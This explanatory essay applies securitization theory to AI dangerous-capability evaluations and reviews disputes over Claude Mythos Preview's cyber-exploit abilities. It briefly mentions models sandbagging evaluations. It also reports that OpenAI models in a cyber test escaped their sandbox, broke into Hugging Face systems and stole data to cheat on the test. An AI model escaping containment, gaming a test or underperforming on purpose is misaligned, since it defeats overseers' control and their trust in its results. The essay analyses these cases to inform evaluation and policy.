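# How findings about dangerous AI capabilities become national-security matters, and what that does to the credibility of evaluations

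## What does it mean to securitize a finding about an AI model?

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that warrants measures outside ordinary politics. Scholars of international relations developed the idea from the late 1980s to explain how issues such as migration, pollution or disease end up in the hands of security officials, and it now applies to AI as well. Companies and governments test new AI models, and some of the results concern abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. Governments have begun to rely on such results when they restrict exports, test models in secret or set aside their usual procedures, as the United States did with an export-control order in June 2026. A finding is securitized when it becomes the grounds for a step like these.

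### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. Developers run these evaluations on their own models, usually before release. Some independent research groups also run them, as do government bodies such as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In cybersecurity tests, evaluators typically put the model in an isolated computing environment, give it a hacker's tools and set it a task, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. In biology, they more often pose written problems or compare how well people do with and without the model.

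A model can pass such a test and still add little to anyone's power to do harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Musheno pictures the path as a ladder. A state weapons laboratory starts most of the way up because it already has staff, money and materials. A novice starts near the bottom, and a model that explains uranium enrichment moves the novice up a rung but doesn't supply the centrifuges. The relevant measure is marginal capability, meaning what the model adds to what an attacker could already do with other available tools. This depends on the attacker as much as on the model, so a score that doesn't specify an attacker omits information an official needs.

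Capability and safeguards call for different tests. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop users from reaching a model's dangerous capabilities. Evaluators measuring capability need the safeguards removed, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that evaluators may get a version of the model without safety training, or may train it further on the dangerous task itself. Evaluators testing safeguards take the model as the public gets it and try to get past them. A method that succeeds, called a jailbreak, shows that a safeguard failed, but only a capability test can show how much harm the model could then enable. A model with dangerous capabilities may be safe enough to release while its safeguards hold, but if its weights (the numerical parameters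 that make up the model) leak or the developer publishes them, attackers have nearly the same access as the evaluators who test capability.

When a model exploits a vulnerability in a test, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that it failed with those prompts, those tools and that much time. In Barnett and Thiergart's terms, evaluations can establish a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Their main example, which is old by the field's standards, is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for discovering and exploiting software flaws. The model at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory). After Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, it exploited 71% on a single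 attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Even the lower bound should be interpreted with care. A model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set, but attackers face other problems, and the model's success rate on those may be different.

The argument about upper bounds is strongest for systems that might act on their own, since such a system could underperform on purpose ("sandbagging") or use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out. It is weaker for misuse by people, as Barnett and Thiergart concede, because testers then only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet even that standard. If a well-funded team spends months on a model without safeguards and can't get it to do anything dangerous,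 that is some evidence about what a lone criminal could do with it, but much weaker evidence about a foreign intelligence service, whose own abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI endangers human survival, so they are hardly neutral about how far to trust a reassuring test, though the Naptime figures don't depend on their views.

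This asymmetry matters politically because people who think a model is dangerous can point to a demonstration, while those who think it is not dangerous can point only to failed attempts to produce one. Critics can always reply that the testers did not try hard enough, and sometimes they are right.

According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. By OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and took information that helped them cheat on the test. This unplanned result is more useful than most benchmark scores as a lower bound on what the models could do.

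### How a threat claim succeeds

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitization theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and their approach is known as the Copenhagen School. They drew on the philosophy of language, where a speech act is an utterance that performs an action, such as a promise or a bet. On this view, calling something a security matter is a speech act because the speaker claims a right to respond by unusual means. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, in which a political community comes to treat something as "an existential threat to a valued referent object", which allows urgent and exceptional measures.

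The theory has five parts. A securitizing actor, often a political leader, claims that a referent object faces an existential threat, meaning a danger to its survival. The referent object might be a state, a national identity or, where AI is concerned, a government's classified networks. The audience consists of those whose acceptance lets the response go ahead. The response is an extraordinary measure, meaning state action that bypasses the usual rules, procedures or publicity because of the claimed threat. Until the audience accepts the claim, it is only a securitizing move. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, quoted in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* (Floyd, 2020), write that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". They add that acceptance need not come from free discussion, since any political order rests on coercion as well as consent.

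AI companies and evaluators do not fit neatly into these roles. Floyd does not discuss AI, but describes two other roles that resemble theirs. A securitization requester cannot impose emergency measures and can only ask a government to do so. Floyd's example is an arms manufacturer, which may ask simply to sell its products or because it perceives a real threat. Other people endorse or oppose a securitization on someone else's behalf once it is under way. Floyd includes among them epistemic communities, experts who are influential because others treat what they say as objective knowledge. An AI developer that warns ministers about its own model looks much like a requester. An evaluator looks like a member of an epistemic community, and shares the weakness Floyd sees in defense experts, whom industry may lobby to present industry interests as knowledge.

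Securitization theory describes how a claim about a threat wins acceptance, and false claims can win it as well as true ones. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) opens with George W. Bush's success in persuading most Americans that Saddam Hussein had a ready stock of weapons of mass destruction, which inspectors never found after the invasion. In Floyd's account of the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2015, the threat was real, and emergency measures continued even though many people in the affected areas at first denied that the disease existed and some attacked emergency workers. Describing a finding about an AI model as securitized therefore does not imply that somebody made it up. It also leaves open the moral question of whether the emergency measures were right.

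### Routine and risk

In the Copenhagen account, a leader declares a threat, an audience accepts the claim and normal rules are set aside. Didier Bigo and others, whom some writers group as the Paris School, think this misses most of what security services do. In *Security Practices* (2010), Balzacq, Basaran, Bigo and colleagues locate security in the routine work of police, border guards, intelligence officers and the private companies that serve them. These professionals sort people and problems into the dangerous and the harmless using technology, habit and know-how, often without any talk of emergency. The laws they use may also be ordinary. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite Tugba Basaran's work on airport waiting zones, which are exceptional spaces that governments create through ordinary legislation.

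For AI, this view shifts attention from emergency orders to standing procedures, such as who needs a clearance to run a test, which agency sees the results first, and what information a procurement form requires. These procedures can make a test result a security matter without anyone declaring a threat.

In *Moving Forward Together*, Bourbeau (2014) argues that neither the Copenhagen nor the Paris view is complete alone. Copenhagen scholars recognize only the most intense moments and have trouble explaining gradual intensification. Paris scholars see little variation in intensity and give little guidance on what separates a security practice from other administration. A declaration may start the process and routine may then entrench it, or officials may build up the routine first and justify it publicly later. An observer of AI policy who follows only speeches and orders will miss a testing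 program that began before them.

Another amendment concerns the kind of danger that speakers invoke. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, separates threats, which directly cause harm and call for defense, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible and call for long-term precaution. Corry holds that the politics of risk is distinct from securitization and has its own dangers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, adapt a scheme by Mark Rhinard and colleagues that counts the politics of both threats and risks as securitization and contrasts them with ordinary politics. The table shows their distinctions, with an invented AI example for each.

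| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers present the issue | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something people can measure, adjust and govern |
| What they call for | Defense against an outside danger | Better governance and resilience | The best balance with other goods |
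| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs |
| Invented AI example | "A rival will turn this model on our networks," so officials restrict it by emergency order | "Models like this could make intrusions easier," so officials require tests before release | "Testing slows useful products," so officials weigh costs against benefits |

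The disagreement over labels has some substance, because if every mandatory safety margin counts as securitization, then so does much of the regulation of drugs and aircraft, and the word no longer picks out anything unusual. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nearly concede this when they discuss the Biden administration's 2023 requirement that developers of large models report their training processes and test results. They observe that such duties are standard in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries and fit easily within normal politics. A more workable dividing line is whether a measure bypasses a rule that would otherwise have applied. Much of what they call risk-based securitization would then count as ordinary regulation described in security vocabulary, and fewer cases would need special explanation.

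Both kinds of claim can concern something larger than a state, usually humanity. Buzan and Wæver later called securitization on this scale macrosecuritization. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, made such a claim in a one-sentence statement in 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Claims about the nation and claims about humanity sometimes support each other. For example, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a state that fears a biological attack on its own people and makes developers limit what their models can do in biology, which also makes other countries safer. The two kinds of claim conflict when a government sees AI mainly as an advantage over a rival, because it then has reason to build AI faster and less cautiously. Nathan Sears, whose 2023 dissertation Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on, regards rivalry between great powers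 as the main reason past attempts to securitize threats to humanity failed.

### Whose acceptance, and how extraordinary?

A standard objection to the theory, which Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka review at length, is that two of its five parts are vague. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote little about the audience and did not explain how an observer would recognize its acceptance. Wæver himself has agreed that "audience" needs a better definition. "Extraordinary" is not much clearer. One researcher proposed treating a change in policy as the sign that securitization has succeeded, but policies change by degrees, and the airport waiting zones suggest that governments can take exceptional measures under ordinary laws.

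Most of the replies distinguish between different audiences. Mark Salter identifies popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, where audiences expect different things of a speaker. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka advise looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose assent empowers someone to act. Paul Roe separates moral support from formal support, using the Iraq war as an example. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to win the moral support of the British public, but the formal support of Parliament was enough for him to go to war.

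Floyd argues that a securitizing claim has, strictly speaking, only two possible audiences, the people it promises to protect and the people it warns off, and that neither group's consent decides the matter. Securitization scholars have given the audience a veto mainly because they value democratic deliberation and would like the audience to have one. Floyd's argument seems right about many emergencies, but it leaves open who does decide. The idea of an enabling audience was meant to answer that question, so it remains more useful for tracing how a particular order came about.

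The audience that has to accept a claim about an AI model may be very small. A statute needs a majority in a legislature, but an executive order may need the agreement of only a few officials, who may have read only a summary of the test. This makes acceptance easier to win and harder for outsiders to observe. Analysts may be tempted to reason in a circle, inferring that the audience accepted the claim because the measure went ahead, and then using the claim to explain the measure. To avoid this, they need separate evidence of what the officials saw and believed, and of which ordinary rule the officials set aside.

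### Threat and risk in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the framework to the United States. They assembled 25 texts from government bodies, from technical and scientific organizations and experts, and from the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They used the software Atlas.ti to label passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They drew the first codes from the theory and added others after an initial round of reading. They then counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together. "Risk" occurred 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. Two of the texts contained no securitizing language.

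The sharpest contrast is between the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress and the president set up to advise them, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the executive order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference largely to institutions, because defense and security bodies describe adversaries while the rest of the executive branch mostly describes risks to manage. They also consider whether it reflects the party in power, since most of the threat-oriented documents date from the first Trump administration, but they leave this open, partly because Trump's 2020 order on federal use of AI leaned toward the language of risk.

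The technical organizations mostly spoke on behalf of humanity. An exception was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee and founder of an AI investment firm, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* presented the United States as representing a "free world" threatened by China.

Twenty-five texts are too few to support much generalization, and the headline comparison rests on two. Those two differ in author, year, administration and genre, so we cannot tell from the percentages which difference produced the contrast. The codes also pick up subject matter along with framing. "Militarization" accounts for 43.7% of codings in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report, but the report was about AI and national security, and an analyst could hardly write it without mentioning the military. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report no check on whether two coders would label the same passages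 alike. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research, and they conclude in favor of managing risks over fighting threats. The most important limitation is that they studied what speakers said and did not measure whether any audience accepted it, so in the theory's terms they found only securitizing moves.

The study does show that American officials had both vocabularies available well before the events of 2026, but vocabulary may not predict policy. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China to explain why similar rhetoric about AI goes with such different practice, and attributes the difference to each system's institutions. In China, for instance, the state treats AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development and responds with comprehensive, state-centered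 regulation.

### From test result to state measure

Securitizing a finding involves five stages: a test result, an interpretation, a threat claim, acceptance of that claim, and a measure to address the threat. They need not occur in that order, since an official who already wants a measure may look for a result to support it. But each stage needs its own evidence, and information can be lost or added at each one.

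The test result omits any abilities the evaluators failed to draw out of the model. It can also suggest abilities the model lacks. A model that steals the answers, as OpenAI's models did from Hugging Face, will get a score that overstates its skill at the set task, even if the theft shows a different and possibly more worrying skill.

A result acquires its meaning when people interpret it, and a study that CSIS cites shows how easily an interpretation can go beyond the evidence. Nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with nonexperts who had only the internet. The ratio of their success rates would be smaller than the ratio of their odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 54% of the other group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate. Concluding from this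 study that "AI lets amateurs make viruses" also assumes that they could do the laboratory work. A trial with 153 participants in a working laboratory found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing the whole sequence of steps. That trial doesn't prove safety, because failing to detect an effect doesn't set an upper limit on it, and the models tested are now well out of date.

The threat claim adds a referent object (the thing said to be threatened), a deadline and usually an enemy, none of which a test contains. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps a novice, but judging whether a particular group wants that help and would use it soon requires intelligence reporting or guesswork. The threat claim also tends to leave out the comparison with existing tools and any benefit to defenders, which can be considerable. Hugging Face, for example, reported using AI to reconstruct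 more than 17,000 logged events from the July intrusion in hours rather than days.

Whether an audience accepts a claim depends partly on the speaker's standing. An official may believe a claim because a respected institute made it, or because it fits an existing worry about a rival, without being able to judge the test. Briefings seldom include the caveats. Officials may also not hear doubts about the finding if the people who hold them lack the clearance to see the evidence or are not at the meeting. An audience may also reject a true finding because it distrusts whoever presents it.

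The measure may reach further than the finding, covering models that nobody tested, or may miss its target, as when officials restrict access to a whole model because one safeguard failed. It also lasts longer than the finding, because models and safeguards change within months, while an order stands until someone withdraws it, even if new test results are reassuring. Later speakers can cite the order as proof that the danger was real. Desecuritization is the return of an issue to ordinary politics. Floyd argues that it takes more than a change of language once securitization has altered policy, because anyone can ask for it but only those with the power to undo the policy can bring it about.

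## Were the claims about Claude Mythos inflated?

On April 7, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it should go first to the people who maintain the world's most important software. Critics soon called this marketing, in effect accusing Anthropic of threat inflation, which means claiming more danger than the evidence supports. Over the next two months, security companies, a government institute and a research group tried to check Anthropic's claim from outside the company.

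The dispute over Mythos Preview mixed three claims, and people were often checking different ones: that the model is capable of serious attacks, that it is uniquely capable, and that releasing it would be dangerous. Testers can establish that it is capable by testing it alone. To show that it is uniquely capable, they have to give other models the same task under the same conditions. The danger of release depends on how much the model adds to what attackers can already do, how quickly defenders repair their software, and how well the developer's safeguards work.

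### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement for the general public, that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use. It reported that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said the model had found nearly all of them without human steering.

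Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos through a program called Project Glasswing. The program began with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It argued that defenders needed a head start because other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, and some of those developers would be less careful about who used them. In the meantime, Anthropic planned to develop safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs, and to release models of this class widely once those were ready.

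Some of the announcement went beyond what any test could show. Anthropic said that economies, public safety and national security were at risk, and called the new capabilities another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". This is a securitizing move, with Anthropic as what Floyd calls a requester. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly urged policymakers to treat Mythos and the trend behind it as "a national security risk requiring urgent action".

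Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the technical evidence the same day, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Their procedure was simple. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read, run and probe the code. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and another copy filtered out trivial findings.

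Outsiders could inspect only the few flaws that developers had already repaired. The best known were a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. They differ in severity. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over, and Carlini and colleagues themselves judged the FFmpeg flaw less than critical and hard to exploit. The FreeBSD flaw was the serious one. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for it, code that used the flaw to give an attacker complete control of the machine over a network.

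More than 99% of the vulnerabilities had not been fixed, so Anthropic withheld the details. For a few, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes that will let anyone confirm later that a particular document existed in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a hash can't be used to tell what the document contains, and that the file could be empty. They also had outside contractors review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. From these results, Carlini and colleagues projected more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities. But Anthropic sends its reviewers the findings that look most severe, so the 198 may not resemble the rest.

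In April, readers had to take the headline number largely on trust. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, which would have helped attackers, but a company with an exaggerated claim could have given the same reason.

### The Firefox test

The clearest comparison with an earlier model involved the web browser Firefox. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of known flaws in Firefox 147 and asked it to build exploits. It succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, had succeeded twice. According to an online digest of Anthropic's longer technical report, under the heading *Firefox 147*, each model had five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash, 250 in all, so the success rates were 72.4% and 0.8%.

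Critics objected that the test left out some of Firefox's defenses. It imitated the part of the browser that handles web pages, but without the process sandbox, which normally separates that part from the rest of the computer. Success on the test therefore doesn't show that a model could take over an ordinary user's machine. Carlini and colleagues disclosed this limitation in a footnote.

A less noticed limitation is that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, according to the digest's *Section 3*. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. The model still kept a large lead, making at least partial progress in 85.2% of attempts, against 7.6% for Opus 4.6. But the 181 successes mostly show that Mythos Preview could exploit two particular flaws very reliably, a narrower finding than the total alone might lead readers to think. Anthropic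 published both limitations, but anyone who repeats only "181 against 2" leaves them out.

In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results from Anthropic's researchers on two new, harder academic benchmarks. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and keeps V8's internal sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 21 of the 41. No other model did so on any of them in the standard setup, and the only other successful entry on the scoreboard, with two out of 41, needed proprietary supporting software. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws, with defenses switched off and a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

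These results answer much, but not all, of the objection to the Firefox test. Complete success on ExploitBench roughly amounts to controlling one browser tab, so a further barrier would still protect the computer. Anthropic also ran the Mythos trials on both benchmarks itself, though ExploitBench's creators then checked the transcripts and confirmed the results.

### Could other models find the same flaws?

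The best-known challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), its founder, Stanislav Fort, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the function containing each one and gave it to eight smaller or cheaper models, most of which anyone can download. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments developers use to bill customers). Only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, while Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Fort concluded that ability in this field is "jagged", with no model best at everything, and that the system around a model matters more than the model.

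At a reader's prompting, Fort also tested the models on the repaired FreeBSD code. GPT-OSS-120b correctly called it safe in all three runs. Three other models wrongly reported a vulnerability every time, which makes their success on the unrepaired code less impressive. A model that flags both versions would be little help to a maintainer with thousands of functions to check.

Vidoc Security, another company that sells AI security tools, set public models a harder task in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026). In each test, it gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 a file known to contain a flaw. The model divided the file into chunks, and separate copies of the model examined one chunk each. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in the cryptography library Botan in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both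 models had only partial success on the remaining two cases, FFmpeg and the cryptography library wolfSSL.

Defenders of Anthropic's claim replied that recognizing a flaw in the right fragment of code is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested this by running five models eight times each on the two operating-system flaws. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compares the models' results when they saw the entire file with their results when they saw only the function containing the flaw.

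| Test | What the models saw | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function, with context or a hint | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models fully explained it |
| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model split into chunks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found it in 3 of 3 runs | Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Semgrep, entire file | The file | No full answer from any model; GPT-5.4 partly right in 2 of 8 runs | No full answer from any model; Opus 4.6 wrong in all 8 runs |
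| Semgrep, one function | The function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 partly right in all 8 runs | Opus 4.6 fully right in 1 run and partly right in 7 |

Vidoc and Semgrep got seemingly contradictory results with Opus 4.6 on the OpenBSD file. It succeeded in all three of Vidoc's runs and failed in all eight of Semgrep's, probably because Vidoc divided the file into chunks. Opus 4.6 did well in Semgrep's test too once it saw only the relevant function. Narrowing the search evidently accounts for much of the success, and software can do that without knowing where the flaw is. Still, Vidoc's researchers chose files that they knew to be flawed. The FreeBSD file alone had 42 chunks, and Vidoc doesn't report how many false alarms came from the chunks without the flaw.

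We also don't know how Mythos Preview would have scored on the same test. Anthropic reported that about a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the famous flaw. It did not report how often the model finds that flaw when given the right file. Opus 4.6's eight failures would be strong evidence of a gap between the models if Mythos Preview succeeds every time, but weak evidence if it succeeds once in fifty.

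Fort answered the objection about fragments with a larger experiment, described in *System Over Model* (2026). AISLE built a simple scanner around one of OpenAI's cheapest models and ran it over roughly 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system. All the experiments cost less than $100 in total. The scanner produced hundreds of candidate bugs. People and coding assistants reviewed the top 30 or 40, and AISLE then reported several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In separate trials on the relevant file, the cheap model found the showcased FreeBSD flaw in two runs out of three. This is good, though limited, evidence that finding flaws doesn't require Mythos. Fort doesn't report rediscovering the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had earlier found in the encryption software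 OpenSSL.

Results from ordinary use are mixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had Mythos Preview scan its code. The scan found one minor vulnerability, and Stenberg called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Other AI tools had already scanned curl, so there may have been little left to find. Fort weakened that explanation in a reply to a penetration tester's LessWrong essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026), by noting that AISLE's system found six more vulnerabilities in curl after Mythos Preview had finished. Fort also reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* (2026) that the system found three more in FreeBSD after Anthropic's search there. Firefox's developers, by contrast, fixed 423 security bugs in April and credited Mythos Preview with 271 of them.

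None of this shows that other models can do everything Mythos Preview can. Fort asked the small models to describe how an exploit might work, but none of them built one, and Vidoc did not attempt the FreeBSD exploit. Fort wrote, "We are not claiming Mythos is not capable". Others were less careful. The Decoder titled its article *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* (2026), although the replications it covered concerned whether Mythos's abilities were unique to it. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the prominent security expert Bruce Schneier saw "no reason to believe that Mythos Preview is unique" and cited AISLE's replication. According to the LessWrong essay, Schneier appears to be an adviser to AISLE.

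The replications also contradicted Anthropic less than their publicity implied. In April, Carlini and colleagues had written that existing public models were "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities" though much worse at exploiting them, and had advised defenders to start using those models at once. The public announcement emphasized this distinction far less. It discussed finding and exploiting vulnerabilities together, which gave readers little reason to suspect that Anthropic's lead might be larger in one than in the other.

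### Simulated attacks and the comparison with GPT-5.5

UK AISI, a government institute, published the first substantial results that did not depend on a company with a commercial interest in the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. UK AISI also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

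The simulation was easier to attack than a real network. It had no human defenders and lacked common defensive software, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. Mythos Preview also started with access to the network. UK AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside, and did not claim to know whether it could attack well-defended ones.

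In late April and May, sceptics made a new argument based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public and no catastrophe had followed. If the two models were equally capable, the sceptics argued, Anthropic's restrictions looked unnecessary.

The apparent tie arose partly because people confused different versions of Mythos Preview. UK AISI first tested an early version, which was weaker than the one Project Glasswing's partners received. By May, when it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI had tested a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 and the early Mythos had each completed it in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

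Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If the newer Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equally good at "The Last Ones", a gap of three or more successes would still appear by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. UK AISI's separate set of narrower, self-contained tasks gives clearer evidence that both models were ahead of the trend. In February, the institute had used those tasks to estimate that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models then substantially exceeded that pace.

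### Epoch AI's review

In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI reached different conclusions about Mythos’ ability to find vulnerabilities and its ability to build exploits.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI explained that the two had looked so close partly because of the confusion over versions and partly because many of the older benchmarks were saturated. Both models scored near the maximum on those benchmarks, so the tests could no longer distinguish them.

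The seven-month estimate is imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and from 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5, so the two overlap. The index also relies heavily on Anthropic's own testing. Epoch AI attributes much of the jump to four benchmarks: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, UK AISI's simulations and a test of thefts from smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency). Anthropic ran the Mythos trials on three of the four. There is no sign that it misreported the results, and UK AISI's findings are consistent with them, but independent testers supplied only a small part of the evidence for the size of the lead.

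Epoch AI could not isolate Claude Mythos's contribution to finding vulnerabilities. It counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organizations, and the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The partners who praised the model had received free credits, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as neutral.

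Epoch AI suspects that the model's advantage in finding vulnerabilities is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves reviewers time. Early users only partly agree. XBOW, which tests systems by attacking them, tried Mythos Preview and found it extremely powerful for auditing source code. XBOW also found that it was weaker at validating exploits and sometimes overstated a finding's practical significance, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

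Epoch AI concluded overall that the capabilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that if they became widely available, defenders would probably have to fix vulnerabilities much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. This supports Anthropic's claims about what Mythos could do, and that it was better at building exploits than every other public model at the time. The claim that it was uniquely able to find vulnerabilities remained unproven.

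### Would release have been dangerous?

A model that excels at building exploits can be dangerous even if it never finds a new flaw. When a developer publishes a fix, anyone can study it to learn what was wrong, and machines whose owners haven't installed it remain exposed. For this reason, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues argue in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026) that disclosed flaws are in some ways more dangerous than unknown ones. In their tests, Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits in hours instead of weeks, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The replications by AISLE and Vidoc don't weaken this argument, because they concern finding flaws. The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is also weak evidence against it, because GPT-5.5 was worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

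How much an unskilled attacker would gain is less certain. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning, but they didn't report how often this failed. Security companies told Axios that such models worked best alongside experienced researchers who could guide them and separate real vulnerabilities from noise. Professional criminal groups have such people, so they may have had more to gain from an early release than novices. UK AISI tested on undefended networks, so its results don't show how either would fare against a company with a competent security team.

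Even by Anthropic's account, restricting Mythos Preview could only delay wider access to its capabilities. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at its level to become widely available within six to twelve months. Later results suggest that it did not keep its lead, at least in finding vulnerabilities. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), Claude Opus 5 found 38.2% of one class of access-control flaw in web applications and Mythos found 13.9%, with similar rates of false alarms. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) reports that a researcher discovered new vulnerabilities with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Once people can download a model with comparable abilities, withholding another one protects much less. These results don't show that restriction was a mistake in April, when nearly all of the flaws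 that Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired.

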